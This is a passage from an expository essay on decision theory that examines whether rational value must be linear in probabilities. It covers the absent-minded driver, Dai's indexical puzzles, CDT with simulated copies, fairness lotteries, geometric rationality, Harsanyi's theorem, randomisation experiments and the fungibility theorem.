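For small ε the squared term hardly matters, so value is approximately linear near any policy, but not over larger changes. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) warns that this approximation can give unreasonable values far from the agent's current policy. Consider a driver who always exits. He calculates that if he continues once, he will exit at the next junction and get 4. He is right about the single departure, but always continuing is worth only 1, and no policy is worth more than 4/3.

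### Not knowing where one is

The driver's uncertainty is indexical: it concerns where or when he is rather than what the world is like. Wei Dai (2009), in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, suggests that independence makes no sense for this kind of uncertainty. An agent that is unsure which possible world is the actual one can ignore what would have happened in the others, because only one of them is real. But if the agent is unsure of its place or time, the other places and times are just as real, and what happens there may affect what happens here or how much it matters.

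Dai's example begins with someone being copied while asleep. The original and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives the person who presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Both want at least one of them to receive a vaccine that works, so they should press C.

Suppose each vaccine has an independent 1/2 chance of working. If both people press A, or both press B, the probability that at least one is protected is 1/2. If both press C, it is 3/4. Since neither knows who is the original, each sees C as an even chance of vaccine A or vaccine B. Yet C is better than both A and B, which appears to violate betweenness.

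Independence appears to fail because the outcome is described as "I get vaccine A". Dai points out that this description can't have a utility, because its value depends on what the other person gets. If the outcome covers both people, pressing C leads to one of them having A and the other B, which is a third outcome rather than a mixture of both having A and both having B. Independence then holds, but Dai notes that the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision.

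A commenter under the post makes the same point with money. Someone enters a room, presses one of two buttons, loses all memory of it, then enters and chooses once more. Button X pays $100 with probability t each time. Button Y pays $150 with probability t, but only if it hasn't paid already. Since $150 is better than $100, independence seems to favour Y for every t. But always pressing X pays an average of $200t, while always pressing Y pays an average of $150(2t − t²), which is less if t is above 2/3.

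The commenter argues that pressing Y gives a t(1 − t/2) chance of $150 rather than t, because the person might be on the second visit with the prize already gone. Independence applies to the lotteries that a choice actually produces, and pressing Y does not produce a lottery with chance t of $150.

The commenter notes that the two presses must be the same unless the person can randomise. Allowing randomisation turns the example into another version of the driver's problem. At t = 2/3, each button is worth about $133. Someone who presses X or Y with equal probability on each visit wins an average of about $67 from X and $83 from Y, for a total of $150. Randomising helps because Y can pay only once, so pressing it a second time adds nothing.

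Another reply in the thread recommends evaluating whole strategies instead of single acts, while requiring the agent to do the same thing in situations it can't tell apart. This is how the driver plans in the bar, and it answers Dai's puzzle. One participant would go further and give up independence for all uncertainty, because even possible worlds can in some sense trade with each other. Another objects that if an agent's possible futures interact, the agent has described them wrongly. That dispute is about updateless choice, and the vaccine and button examples don't depend on it.

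Dai expects that the probability of being at a location will need an instrumental meaning in some extended decision theory. The driver's probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5 already have one, because they are the weights that make a decision about a single occasion agree with the slope of the whole policy's value.

### When other parts of the world depend on the policy

In these examples, the same agent acts more than once. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether similar weights exist when predictors or similar agents respond to the agent's policy. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second box contains $1,000. A causal reasoner takes both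 boxes, since their contents are already settled, and so usually ends up with $1,000. But the predictor may have made its prediction by simulating the agent. If the agent thinks it has an even chance of being the simulation, its choice may determine whether the predictor fills the opaque box, and taking only that box is worth $499,500 more in expectation than taking both.

Cooper and colleagues generalise this idea. In their model, various parts of the world act with probabilities that are functions of the agent's policy. In one example, Dorothea cooperates with probability p in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. She gets 2 for defecting, plus 3 if Theodora cooperates. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. On each occasion she cooperates with probability

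F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea's value is then 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which is highest when p is about 0.88.

The formula for F describes someone who runs three independent simulations of Dorothea, then does what the majority of them do with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore suppose that she is equally likely to be herself or any one of six simulations. Cooper and colleagues prove that a function can be translated into simulations in this way exactly when it is a polynomial that can be written with non-negative coefficients. In such cases, an agent whose probability others respond to is in the same position as an agent that uses its probability several times.

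Their main result covers any differentiable dependence on the agent's policy, including cases where no finite number of simulations would reproduce it exactly. The more strongly a part of the world responds to the policy, the more weight the agent gives to being that part. A policy is ratifiable if a causal reasoner who expects to follow it sees no reason to depart from it. With these beliefs, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise its value at first order. The best policy always meets this condition.

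Dorothea also has no reason to depart from always defecting, which is worth about 2.08, or from cooperating with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy available and is worth about 1.68. The best policy is worth about 2.19. So the result shows that causal reasoning is compatible with the best policy, but it may not lead the agent there. When nobody is running a simulation, the beliefs are also hard to accept as ordinary beliefs about the world, and they seem more natural as weights in a calculation of slopes.

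The approach can fail if the dependence is discontinuous, because in some such problems the best policy is not ratifiable under any beliefs that meet two modest conditions. The first is that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, with its act making the copy more likely to do the same. The second is that it gives no probability to situations that its policy never leads to. The theorem for differentiable dependence also does not cover the guessing game, because the predictor's guess switches discontinuously as p passes 1/2.

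The results also require the agent and its copies to randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show why with an example in which an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the agent and the simulation randomise independently, the best policy is to choose a box by tossing a fair coin, which finds the money half the time and is worth $0.50 on average. If they share the same random draw, they always take the same box, so the agent never finds the money and the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither will reason that the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, so paying $1 to open one is a good bet.

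With the shared draw, taking a box with probability p is worth −p dollars, so value is linear in p again. Adding up the gains from single departures gives the wrong slope, because a shared draw changes both acts together, as the driver's single toss in the bar does, and neither act can depart from the policy alone. If the policy is to take neither box, a simulation that departs gains nothing and a real agent that departs gains $0.50, so the sum is positive even though the policy's value falls as p rises.

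## Can it be rational to care about the probabilities themselves?

### One treat and two children

In the guessing game and on the highway, the agents ranked lotteries linearly, and their value curved in p only because p changed the lotteries on offer. But an agent's ranking of lotteries can itself be non-linear, because the agent cares how likely the outcomes were. The usual example is about fairness. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* discusses a version of a case that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967. An impartial decision-maker has one indivisible good, and can give it to Robbie, give it to Bobbie or toss a fair coin between them. They have equal claims, so it is equally good for either to have it. Many people still think the toss is better than giving it to either of them directly. Machina's (1989) *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected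 Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* describes a mother who has the same preference when she has one treat and two children.

Let A be the lottery in which Robbie gets the treat for certain and B the one in which Bobbie does. The mother is indifferent between A and B. Independence implies that a fair toss between them is exactly as good as either, but she thinks the toss is better, so she violates both independence and betweenness. Nobody is predicting her or reading her odds, and the toss leads to A half the time and B half the time, so the outcome map is linear and only her value function is nonlinear.

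Her preference looks odd if we consider each result of the coin toss separately. If the coin lands heads, Robbie gets the treat, which is no better than giving it to him directly. If it lands tails, the same is true of Bobbie. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this comparison covers only who gets the treat. Giving it directly to Robbie means he has a chance of 1 and Bobbie has a chance of 0, whereas the toss gives each a chance of ½. Someone who doesn't mind which of them gets the treat may still care how the chances are divided.

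They suggest that a half chance of a good is often worth more than half as much as the good. Suppose, for example, that the mother values a child's chance x of getting the treat at √x, and adds the values for the two children. If Robbie's chance is p, the total is √p + √(1 − p), which is 1 if either child is certain to get the treat and about 1.41 if she tosses a fair coin.

### From neutral chances to linear value

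The orthodox view is that chances matter only because of what they are chances of. It is good to have a lottery ticket before the draw, but once it has won, it should make no difference whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten billion. Stefánsson and Bradley call this premise Chance Neutrality, and their derivation of linearity depends on it.

They work in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which gives propositions both degrees of belief and values. Let A1, A2 and so on be outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and let L be the proposition that their chances are α1, α2 and so on. The derivation has three steps.

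1. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each would be. So V(L) is the sum of P(Ai given L) × V(Ai and L).
2. The Principal Principle, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis, requires an agent that knows the chance of something to believe it to the same degree, unless it has some other evidence about how things will turn out. So P(Ai given L) = αi.
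3. By Chance Neutrality, an outcome is worth the same whatever its chance was. So V(Ai and L) = V(Ai).

Putting these together, V(L) is the sum of αiV(Ai), which is linear in the chances.

Chances can also carry information. A patient might care how rare a disease is because rare diseases are less likely to have a treatment. To exclude such reasons, Stefánsson and Bradley give a second version of the proof, in which each outcome specifies everything except the chances.

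Without Chance Neutrality, the derivation stops after the second step, with V(L) equal to the sum of αiV(Ai and L). The values being averaged can now change with the chances, so V(L) can be any function of the chances. Someone who rejects Chance Neutrality therefore can't use this derivation to justify linearity, though there might be others.

Giving up the Principal Principle instead is hard to defend. Suppose Alice wants $100, and knows that one lottery gives her a 0.3 chance of winning it and another gives her a 0.2 chance. If she believes she is more likely to win the second, she will choose it, and so knowingly take the smaller chance of the only thing she wants. Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that practical rationality requires the principle, and that Chance Neutrality is the premise to drop.

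Two of their examples are direct objections to Chance Neutrality. Ann climbs mountains partly because it is dangerous. She doesn't want to be hurt and avoids climbs that are too risky, but a climb with no risk is worth little to her. Bob doesn't want his father's spare watch, but he is outraged when his father decides to give it to Bob's sibling. He is satisfied once his father agrees to toss a coin for it, even though he may still not get it.

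A defender of Chance Neutrality can reply that Ann values the danger only as a means to excitement or respect. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that she wouldn't value a simulated climb as much even if it were equally exciting, and that she wants respect only if she has earned it by facing a real risk. This is persuasive about Ann, though it relies on her being the judge of what she values. Bob's case is harder to explain in this way, because having a chance is part of what he means by fair treatment.

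*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) asks more generally whether an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects help to define its ends or only reflect what the prospects may lead to. Chance Neutrality is reasonable for an agent whose attitudes only reflect what the prospects may lead to, but it is much less clear why an agent should accept it if its attitudes help to define its ends.

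Stefánsson and Bradley's main argument against linearity uses a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. It concerns someone for whom each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, and who at every level of wealth would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or win $11. If her value is linear in probabilities, the next $11 must be worth no more to her than the last $10, so a dollar's value falls to at most 10/11 of what it was each time she becomes $21 richer. With $1,000 more, an extra dollar would be worth little more than 1% of what it is worth now. The values shrink so quickly that even an infinite number of extra dollars has a finite worth, and she would have to refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $145 or win an unlimited sum. Stefánsson and Bradley think it is reasonable to refuse the small bet and absurd to refuse the large one, so they conclude that rationality doesn't require linearity.

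This is weaker than the fairness case. It assumes that she would refuse the small bet however rich she was, which Stefánsson and Bradley admit is open to doubt. It also assumes that utility depends on total wealth. If it depended on gains and losses relative to her current wealth, refusing the small bet at every level of wealth would only show that losing $10 is at least as bad as winning $11 is good. It would show nothing about the value of larger gains, so she could keep linearity and take the large bet.

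Stefánsson and Bradley also say that they are not arguing against independence. If a chance x of a single good is worth √x, value is not linear in x, but the agent still ranks chances of that good by size, as an expected-utility maximiser would. The curve affects the ranking when the agent can divide chances between two people, as the mother can.

They reject linearity for chances but keep it for degrees of belief. Suppose Bob's father had secretly picked one of his children instead of tossing a coin. Bob might think he was as likely to have been picked as not, but he would be unsure which of two unfair things had happened. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, this uncertain situation is worth the average of the two. So an agent can care about chances that a coin creates and still be linear in probabilities that only reflect its ignorance.

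Bradley and Stefánsson use the same idea to explain why people betting on Ellsberg's urn want to toss a coin to choose the colour. Suppose a chance x of winning is worth √x to an agent who thinks every proportion r of red balls is equally likely. A bet on red is then worth the average of √r as r goes from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a ½ chance of winning whatever is in the urn, which is worth about 0.71 before the coin lands. The agent prefers the coin even though its beliefs are precise, so Elga's argument that rational beliefs must be precise does not rule out this preference.

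### A geometric average of utilities

Scott Garrabrant's geometric rationality also lets an agent prefer a toss, but the preference comes from how the agent combines several utility functions, which could belong to different people or to different parts of one agent. The agent gives each function a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. To value a lottery, it first calculates the lottery's expected utility under each function. It then takes the geometric average of the results by raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying them together. With two equally weighted functions, this is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities.

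Suppose the two functions are those of the mother's children. A has utilities (1, 0), meaning 1 for Robbie and 0 for Bobbie, and B has utilities (0, 1). A lottery that gives A with probability p has an expected utility of p for Robbie and 1 − p for Bobbie, so its value is

V = √(p(1 − p)).

| Probability of A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
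| Geometric average | 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0 |

The ordinary average makes the mother indifferent to p, while the geometric average makes a fair toss best. If she gives Robbie's utility a weight of w, the weighted geometric average is p^w × (1 − p)^(1 − w), which is highest at p = w. So if w is 2/3, Robbie gets the treat with probability 2/3, whereas with a weighted sum he would always get it.

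The agent in the guessing game also got 0 at either end and ½ in the middle, but the two cases differ when a coin is tossed first. If the mother tosses a fair coin to decide whether Robbie's chance will be 0.2 or 0.8, his overall chance is ½ and the plan is worth 0.5 to her, although a chance of 0.2 or 0.8 alone is worth only 0.4. The same toss gained the agent in the guessing game nothing, because the nonlinearity there was in the outcome map rather than in V. A geometric average of expected utilities is always a concave function of the lottery, so an agent that uses one never ranks a mixture below both of its parts and often ranks it above both.

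It can also violate independence without preferring any mixture. In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of being offered a job in California, where he would much rather live than in either city and which Alice would like about as much as Boston. For illustration, let Alice's utilities be 0.6 for Atlanta, 0.4 for Boston and 0.4 for California, and let Bob's be 0.2, 0.4 and 1. If Atlanta and Boston were the only options, they would choose Boston, because the geometric mean of their utilities is √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.4 for Boston and √(0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.35, for Atlanta.

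Now they plan what to do if the job falls through. With Atlanta as the fallback, the expected utilities are 0.44 for Alice and 0.84 for Bob, and the plan is worth about 0.61. With Boston, they are 0.4 and 0.88, and the plan is worth about 0.59. The couple choose Atlanta because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants. Mixing the same chance of California into both options has reversed their ranking of the two cities, which violates independence.

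Garrabrant accepts this and rejects independence. His reason is that the couple care about being fair to each other across all the ways things could turn out, not only in the one that happens. This is a good reason if there are several interests to be fair to. But an agent with only one utility function has nothing to average, so geometric rationality reduces to maximising expected utility.

The rule also has a drawback. V is 0 if Robbie gets the treat for certain, and it is also 0 if the mother throws the treat away. One could avoid this by assigning some positive utility to a child who goes without, but the choice of number then matters a lot. Suppose Robbie's utility is ½ when he goes without, because he has other treats, and everything else is as before. The value becomes √(½(1 + p)(1 − p)), which is highest at p = 0, so Bobbie should always get the treat. Moving the zero of a utility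 function makes no difference to an expected-utility maximiser, but it can change which lottery has the highest geometric average. Using a geometric average therefore requires information that the children's preferences between lotteries don't provide, such as a shared starting point from which to measure their gains.

### Writing the procedure into the outcome

Defenders of independence usually reply that the example leaves something out of the outcomes. Going without after a fair toss is different from being passed over, and if these count as different outcomes, the toss is not a mixture of A and B. Stefánsson and Bradley associate this strategy with the philosopher John Broome. Suppose that either child getting the treat is worth 1 if a toss decides it and 0.8 if the mother chooses. The toss is then worth 1 and giving the treat directly is worth 0.8, so the mother maximises expected utility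 by preferring the toss.

A fuller description of the outcome rescued independence in Dai's vaccine example. It works less well here, because recording that there was a toss doesn't explain why the mother wants a fair one. If either child winning a toss is worth 1, then a toss that gives Robbie a 99% chance is also worth 1. The same problem arises if the outcome records what decided who got the treat, such as "the coin landed heads, so Robbie got the treat". A mother who only wants to abide by the coin can do so however biased it is. To explain her preference for even odds, the outcomes have to include the odds.

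Let r(p) be the outcome in which Robbie gets the treat after having an overall chance p of getting it, and let b(p) be the outcome in which Bobbie gets it after Robbie had a chance p. A toss that gives Robbie a chance p leads to r(p) with probability p and to b(p) otherwise. Giving the treat directly to Robbie leads to r(1), and giving it directly to Bobbie leads to b(0). An even mixture of these two lotteries should lead to r(1) half the time and to b(0) the other half. But in r(1) Robbie was certain to get the treat, and in this mixture he had only a half chance. The mixture is therefore impossible, and so is any other mixture of two lotteries that give Robbie different chances.

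The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem needs an agent that ranks all mixtures. If we leave out the impossible ones, independence has almost nothing left to apply to, and expected utility puts no limit on how the mother ranks the odds. Let h(p) be any function at all, and give both r(p) and b(p) a utility of h(p). The expected utility of a toss with chance p is then

p × h(p) + (1 − p) × h(p) = h(p).

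This formula fits a mother who loves fair tosses, one who hates them, and one who thinks Robbie's chance should be exactly 37%. Stefánsson and Bradley object in general that unlimited redescription trivialises decision theory, as Broome himself warned, and this is a clear case of that problem.

Alternatively, we can keep the impossible lotteries and ask the mother to rank them. She then has to compare, for example, a trip to the zoo with a certainty of r(½), in which Robbie is sure to get the treat and has only a half chance of getting it. No choice she could face would reveal this preference, and it is hard to see what it would be based on. Even if she has such preferences, her value is linear only in the probabilities of these elaborate outcomes and not in p, because changing p changes which outcomes can happen.

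A middle way is to record Robbie's chance at a fixed time, say just before the final toss. Earlier coins can then mix the lotteries without contradiction. If an early coin decides whether Robbie's later chance will be 1 or 0, the result is an even mixture of r(1) and b(0). But the early coin then does nothing for fairness, and the value is linear in the early coin's probability and non-linear in the final toss's. This resembles the predictor that reads the agent's setting after a preliminary coin has chosen it. The view is coherent, but its holders have to explain why only the final toss matters for fairness.

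Stefánsson and Bradley also include chances in the outcomes, but openly, to give up Chance Neutrality. This works better in Jeffrey's theory, which averages over the ways a proposition could be true and doesn't require the agent to rank mixtures that could never occur. Stefánsson and Bradley keep expected utility with respect to belief, and they don't claim to have preserved linearity in the chances.

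### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding people's utilities. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and so do those of an observer who ranks lotteries on everyone's behalf. Suppose also that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Harsanyi proved that the observer must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the people's expected utilities.

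The proof starts from the indifference condition, which implies that the observer's value for a lottery depends only on the list of expected utilities it gives to the people involved. When we mix two lotteries, we average their lists. Because the observer satisfies the axioms, some value function that fits the observer's ranking is linear, so it assigns the averaged list the average of the two values. A function that always does this is a weighted sum of the expected utilities, plus a constant.

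For the mother's two children, the sum is w1p + w2(1 − p), which is linear in p. If the weights are equal, the sum is the same for every p, so a fair toss is exactly as good as giving the treat to either child. Bradley and Stefánsson note that Diamond took his example to refute this form of utilitarianism.

The geometric average meets the indifference condition, since it also depends only on the list of expected utilities, and it allows each person to satisfy all the axioms. Harsanyi's theorem therefore implies that an observer who uses it must violate one of the axioms, in particular independence. The mother's preference calls independence into question, so the theorem can't show that she is wrong unless we have another reason to think that independence applies to her. It does show that she can't strictly prefer the toss while keeping independence for her ranking and treating the children's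 preferences as all that matters.

Stefánsson and Bradley have another example that is awkward for both rules. Ann and Bob are dying of cancer, and a doctor can either treat one of them for certain or take a 50-50 gamble on treating both or neither. An equal sum ranks these options equally. Some people would treat one for certain because treating nobody is such a bad result, and others would take the gamble because it gives both a chance. If treatment is worth 1 and no treatment 0, the geometric average puts treating Ann for certain at 0 and the gamble at ½. But it also gives ½ to tossing a coin and treating whoever wins, which also gives each of them a 50% chance but guarantees that one is treated. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is better than the gamble cares about how Ann's and Bob's outcomes are correlated, which neither rule can take into account.

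### What people choose and what they endorse

Like the mother, many people choose to randomise, even when nobody else is affected. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked subjects to choose between lotteries with known odds, and repeated each question three times. In one part, the repetitions were far apart and subjects did not know about them. In another, they came one after another, and subjects knew this in advance. For some questions, subjects could also pay a small fee to have a simulated coin choose for them. The experimenters paid each subject for one round picked at random, so choosing the first lottery twice and the second once in effect mixed them with odds of 2 to 1.

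When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of subjects gave different answers to the same question at least once, which could be because they had changed their minds or made mistakes. But 71% did so even when the repetitions came in a row, and 79% of them said afterwards that it was deliberate, often mentioning hedging or diversification. Almost all the variation was in questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In a follow-up with ten times the stakes, half the subjects still varied their answers.

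An expected-utility maximiser can also vary its answers if it is indifferent between the lotteries, but it would never pay for a mixture. The paid coin is therefore better evidence, and 29% of subjects bought it at least once. *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) makes indifference an even less likely explanation. Subjects compared a fixed option with one that varied over a list of values, and they could randomise on every row. Someone who values money in the ordinary way should be indifferent on one row at most, but the majority chose to randomise in most questions, and over very large ranges.

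To explain deliberate randomising, Agranov and Ortoleva use a model in which a person has several utility functions for money. For each function, the person finds the certain sum that is as good as the lottery, and then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. If two lotteries each do badly by a different function, a mixture of them may not do too badly by either function. This resembles geometric rationality, with a worst case in place of the average. But buying the coin doesn't show that somebody has such preferences, since they may just dislike having to decide. Agranov and Ortoleva mention other work that attributes randomising to an aversion to responsibility.

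They also describe an experiment by Kircher and colleagues that is closer to Diamond's case. Subjects could keep €7.50 and give another person nothing, take €5 each, or choose a lottery between these two options. About a third chose the lottery, which shows that some people randomise when dividing money. But one option was fairer than the other, so the lottery may have been a compromise between fairness and self-interest.

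Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, give a reason to be cautious about concluding that people have a non-linear value function. They had 168 students make 50 choices each, dividing a budget between three assets that paid out in three equally likely states. For each student, they calculated how far the budgets would have to shrink before the choices fitted a theory. A score of 1 means no shrinking is needed.

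Only 28% of the students scored above 0.95 for consistency with some value function that always favours better odds of better prizes, and 16% scored above 0.95 for consistency with expected utility. The average scores were 0.875 and 0.852. Most of the students' departure from expected utility therefore remained even when independence was not required. For 85% of them, the departure from any such value function was larger than the further departure added by requiring independence. Most rivals of expected utility drop only independence, so they could explain these choices only slightly better. The task did not let the students toss a coin and involved no second person, so it is evidence about attitudes to money rather than fairness.

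People may not choose what they think they ought to choose. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) asked 237 subjects whether they wanted choices made for them according to certain axioms. The subjects then chose between lotteries, saw how their choices compared with the axioms, and could revise both their choices and their decisions about the axioms. The closest of these axioms to independence was branch independence. It requires that if two lotteries give the same payoff with the same probability, replacing that payoff with the same new one in both does not change which lottery a person prefers.

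The mother violates this axiom as well. If Robbie will get the treat on tails, she would rather that Bobbie got it on heads, and vice versa.

Only 40% of subjects initially endorsed branch independence, compared with 83% for the rule that one should take better odds of better prizes. The rule that two lotteries with the same probabilities for the same payoffs should be treated alike, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern set-up takes for granted, was endorsed by 54%. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the subject corrected it and endorsed the axiom, and as intentional if the subject stood by it and rejected the axiom. Across all four axioms tested, about a quarter of the response patterns clearly fit one of these categories. Of these, about 70% were intentional violations, rising to 91% for branch independence.

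Nearly half of the subjects could be classified. Of these, 52% intentionally violated at least one axiom, 24% violated axioms only by mistake, and 24% never violated any.

In an earlier experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), by contrast, most subjects changed their choices to fit the axioms. Herweg and colleagues argue that the design of that experiment favoured the axioms, partly because it presented them beside implausible alternatives and followed up only subjects who had endorsed them. When Herweg and colleagues restrict their own data to subjects who endorsed branch independence at the start, the share of violations of it that were intentional falls from 91% to 63%. Their lotteries also paid money to one person, and in some cases following an axiom might lead to regret. Somebody could reject branch independence because of that possible regret and still think that the mother has no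 reason to toss a coin.

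## Does the ability to randomise force an agent to maximise a linear function?

One argument for linearity starts from an agent's ability to choose at random between any two of its policies by tossing a coin. The conclusion is that unless the agent maximises some weighted sum of the things it values, it could get more of one of them without getting less of any other. This argument does not rely on anyone finding the independence axiom attractive.

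### The argument in two dimensions

Demski's *Complete Class* gives an example in which an agent has three options, worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), where the two numbers are the option's utilities in two possible worlds. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in both worlds and better in one. None of the three dominates another, yet no weighted sum puts (2, 2) first. With weight w on the first number and 1 − w on the second, (2, 2) scores 2, while the others score 10 − 9w and 1 + 9w. Those add up to 11, so one of them always scores at least 5.5.

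If the agent can toss coins, a fair toss between (1, 10) and (10, 1) is worth 5.5 on average in both worlds, so it dominates (2, 2). Changing the odds gives every point on the line segment between (1, 10) and (10, 1), where x + y = 11, and tosses that include (2, 2) fill in the triangle with the three options as its corners. Only the points on that segment are undominated, and all of them maximise x + y.

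The same thing happens whenever the set of achievable points is convex. For any undominated point z, the points that would dominate it lie above it, to its right or both, in a quarter of the plane with its corner at z. None of them is achievable, so the quarter-plane and the achievable set don't overlap. Both sets are convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. The line must pass through z because z is both achievable and the corner of the quarter-plane.

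The line has the equation ax + by = c, with the achievable points on the side where ax + by is at most c. Neither a nor b can be negative, because otherwise moving far enough right or up within the quarter-plane would cross the line. So z maximises ax + by, a weighted sum with no negative weights. With more than two values, a hyperplane (the counterpart of a line in higher dimensions) replaces the line. *Proof of fungibility theorem* (2013) covers any finite list of values. The proof doesn't guarantee that an undominated option exists, but one does exist if the achievable set is closed and bounded.

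### What the weights stand for

In *A fungibility theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nisan (2013) applies this to someone with several values, such as their own welfare, their family's and the survival of civilisation. If we ignore the difficulty of calculating and assume that the person can commit to a plan, they are in effect choosing one policy today for the rest of their life. They can mix any two policies by tossing a coin today. If their policy doesn't maximise any weighted sum of these values, another policy would, in expectation, give them more of at least one value and no less of the others. The ratio between two weights is then the rate at which to trade one value for the other.

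Nisan thinks the supporting-hyperplane argument gives even people who violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms a reason to maximise a linear function, because doing so would get them more of what they already want. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives them no such reason, because it applies only to agents who already satisfy the axioms.

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem uses the same geometry, with possible worlds in place of values. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are probabilities. If there are finitely many worlds and acts, any undominated rule for choosing acts therefore maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the worlds. Conversely, a rule that maximises expected utility for an assignment of probabilities all above zero is never dominated. Demski prefers this argument to ones that exploit an irrational agent through a series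 of bets, because here one points out the irrationality by helping the agent.

The theorem is weaker than it may appear, because the probabilities need not be the agent's own. Someone who is 99% sure of the first world can choose (1, 10) without choosing a dominated option, even though by their own beliefs it is worth 1.09 and (10, 1) is worth 9.91. This choice satisfies the theorem because (1, 10) is the best option for anyone who thinks the first world less likely than the second.

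Some of the weights may also have to be zero. A commenter under Demski's post imagines a forecaster who states a probability p that a coin will land heads, and loses (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it doesn't. Stating 0 is undominated, because every other forecast does worse on tails. But it minimises expected loss only if the weight on heads is zero.

### Each value is already an average

For the argument to work, any two policies P and Q and any probability α must have a policy R such that

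v(R) = αv(P) + (1 − α)v(Q)

for every value v on the list. The coin provides the policy R. The equation holds because Nisan defines v(P) as the expected amount of v under P, which is already linear in probabilities. The theorem then shows how to combine several values of this kind. It gives no reason why each of them should be linear in the first place.

The three-option example relies on the same assumption. In either world the coin gives 1 or 10, never the average of 5.5, so an agent that judges options by their worst result would rather have a certain 2. The option (2, 2) is dominated only if the agent already averages the coin's results within each world.

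In a comment on Nisan's post, Wei Dai objects that if fairness is one of his values, it may depend on the whole lottery rather than on the history that results. Nisan replies that the theorem assumes a source of randomness that the values ignore, and treats the agent and its coin as if they were outside the world. The reply makes the assumption clear, but the assumption excludes the mother who tosses a coin to allocate her one treat, and it gives her no reason to change her mind.

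Demski tries to derive independence instead of assuming it. He splits each world in two, according to how the coin lands. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but would rather toss between B and C than between A and C. If it replaced B with A in the worlds where the coin lands heads, it would do better there and no worse elsewhere. But this is an improvement only if the agent ranks what happens after heads regardless of what would have happened after tails, and the mother does not. Splitting the worlds also defeats the earlier argument against (2, 2). In the worlds where the coin leads to 1, the safe option still gives 2, so the coin no longer dominates it.

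Averaging each value separately can also go wrong when the values interact. Another commenter under *A fungibility theorem* imagines someone who can have 1,000 units of food, 1,000 units of water, or 100 of each, and who survives for about as many days as they have units of the scarcer one. A fair coin toss between the first two options gives an average of 500 units of each, which is more of both than the third option gives. But either outcome leaves the person without food or without water, so they die after about a day instead of about 100 days. Food and water matter here only as means to survival, so the list of values should contain days of life instead. But the list then has only one value, which leaves nothing for the theorem to combine.

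### Weights that change with the options

Even if each value is linear, the argument gives weights for each undominated choice, which may differ between sets of options. An agent might value a lottery between A and B at √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of A, as the geometric average does for the two children. If it can choose any p from 0 to 0.3, it picks 0.3, as if A were better than B, but if it can choose any p from 0.7 to 1, it picks 0.7, as if B were better.

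A utility function that ranks A above B fits only the first choice, and one that ranks B above A fits only the second. If A and B have equal utility, every p is equally good, so both choices are permitted, but the utility function doesn't explain why the agent makes either one.

Even this way out disappears if randomising has a small cost. Let there be a third outcome, in which the agent gets nothing, and let it value a lottery at the square root of the chance of A times the chance of B. On one menu, it can have B for certain, or a lottery with a 0.3 chance of A, a 0.69 chance of B and a 0.01 chance of nothing, or any mixture of the two. It takes the lottery, which is worth about 0.45 to it, while B for certain is worth 0. If nothing has utility 0, an expected-utility maximiser takes the lottery only if

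0.3u(A) + 0.69u(B) ≥ u(B),

so A must be at least 31/30 as good as B. On a second menu, with A and B swapped, the agent's choice requires B to be at least 31/30 as good as A. If A and B are both better than nothing, no utility function fits both choices.

Machina (1982) offers a way to describe such agents in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*. He shows that the main tools of expected utility analysis don't need independence, only preferences that vary smoothly with the probabilities. A smooth V is approximately linear near any given lottery, and the linear approximation is the expectation of a "local utility function". For √(p(1 − p)), the approximation is the tangent to the curve at the current p. The tangent's heights at p = 1 and p = 0 are the local utilities of A and B.

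| Current probability of A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
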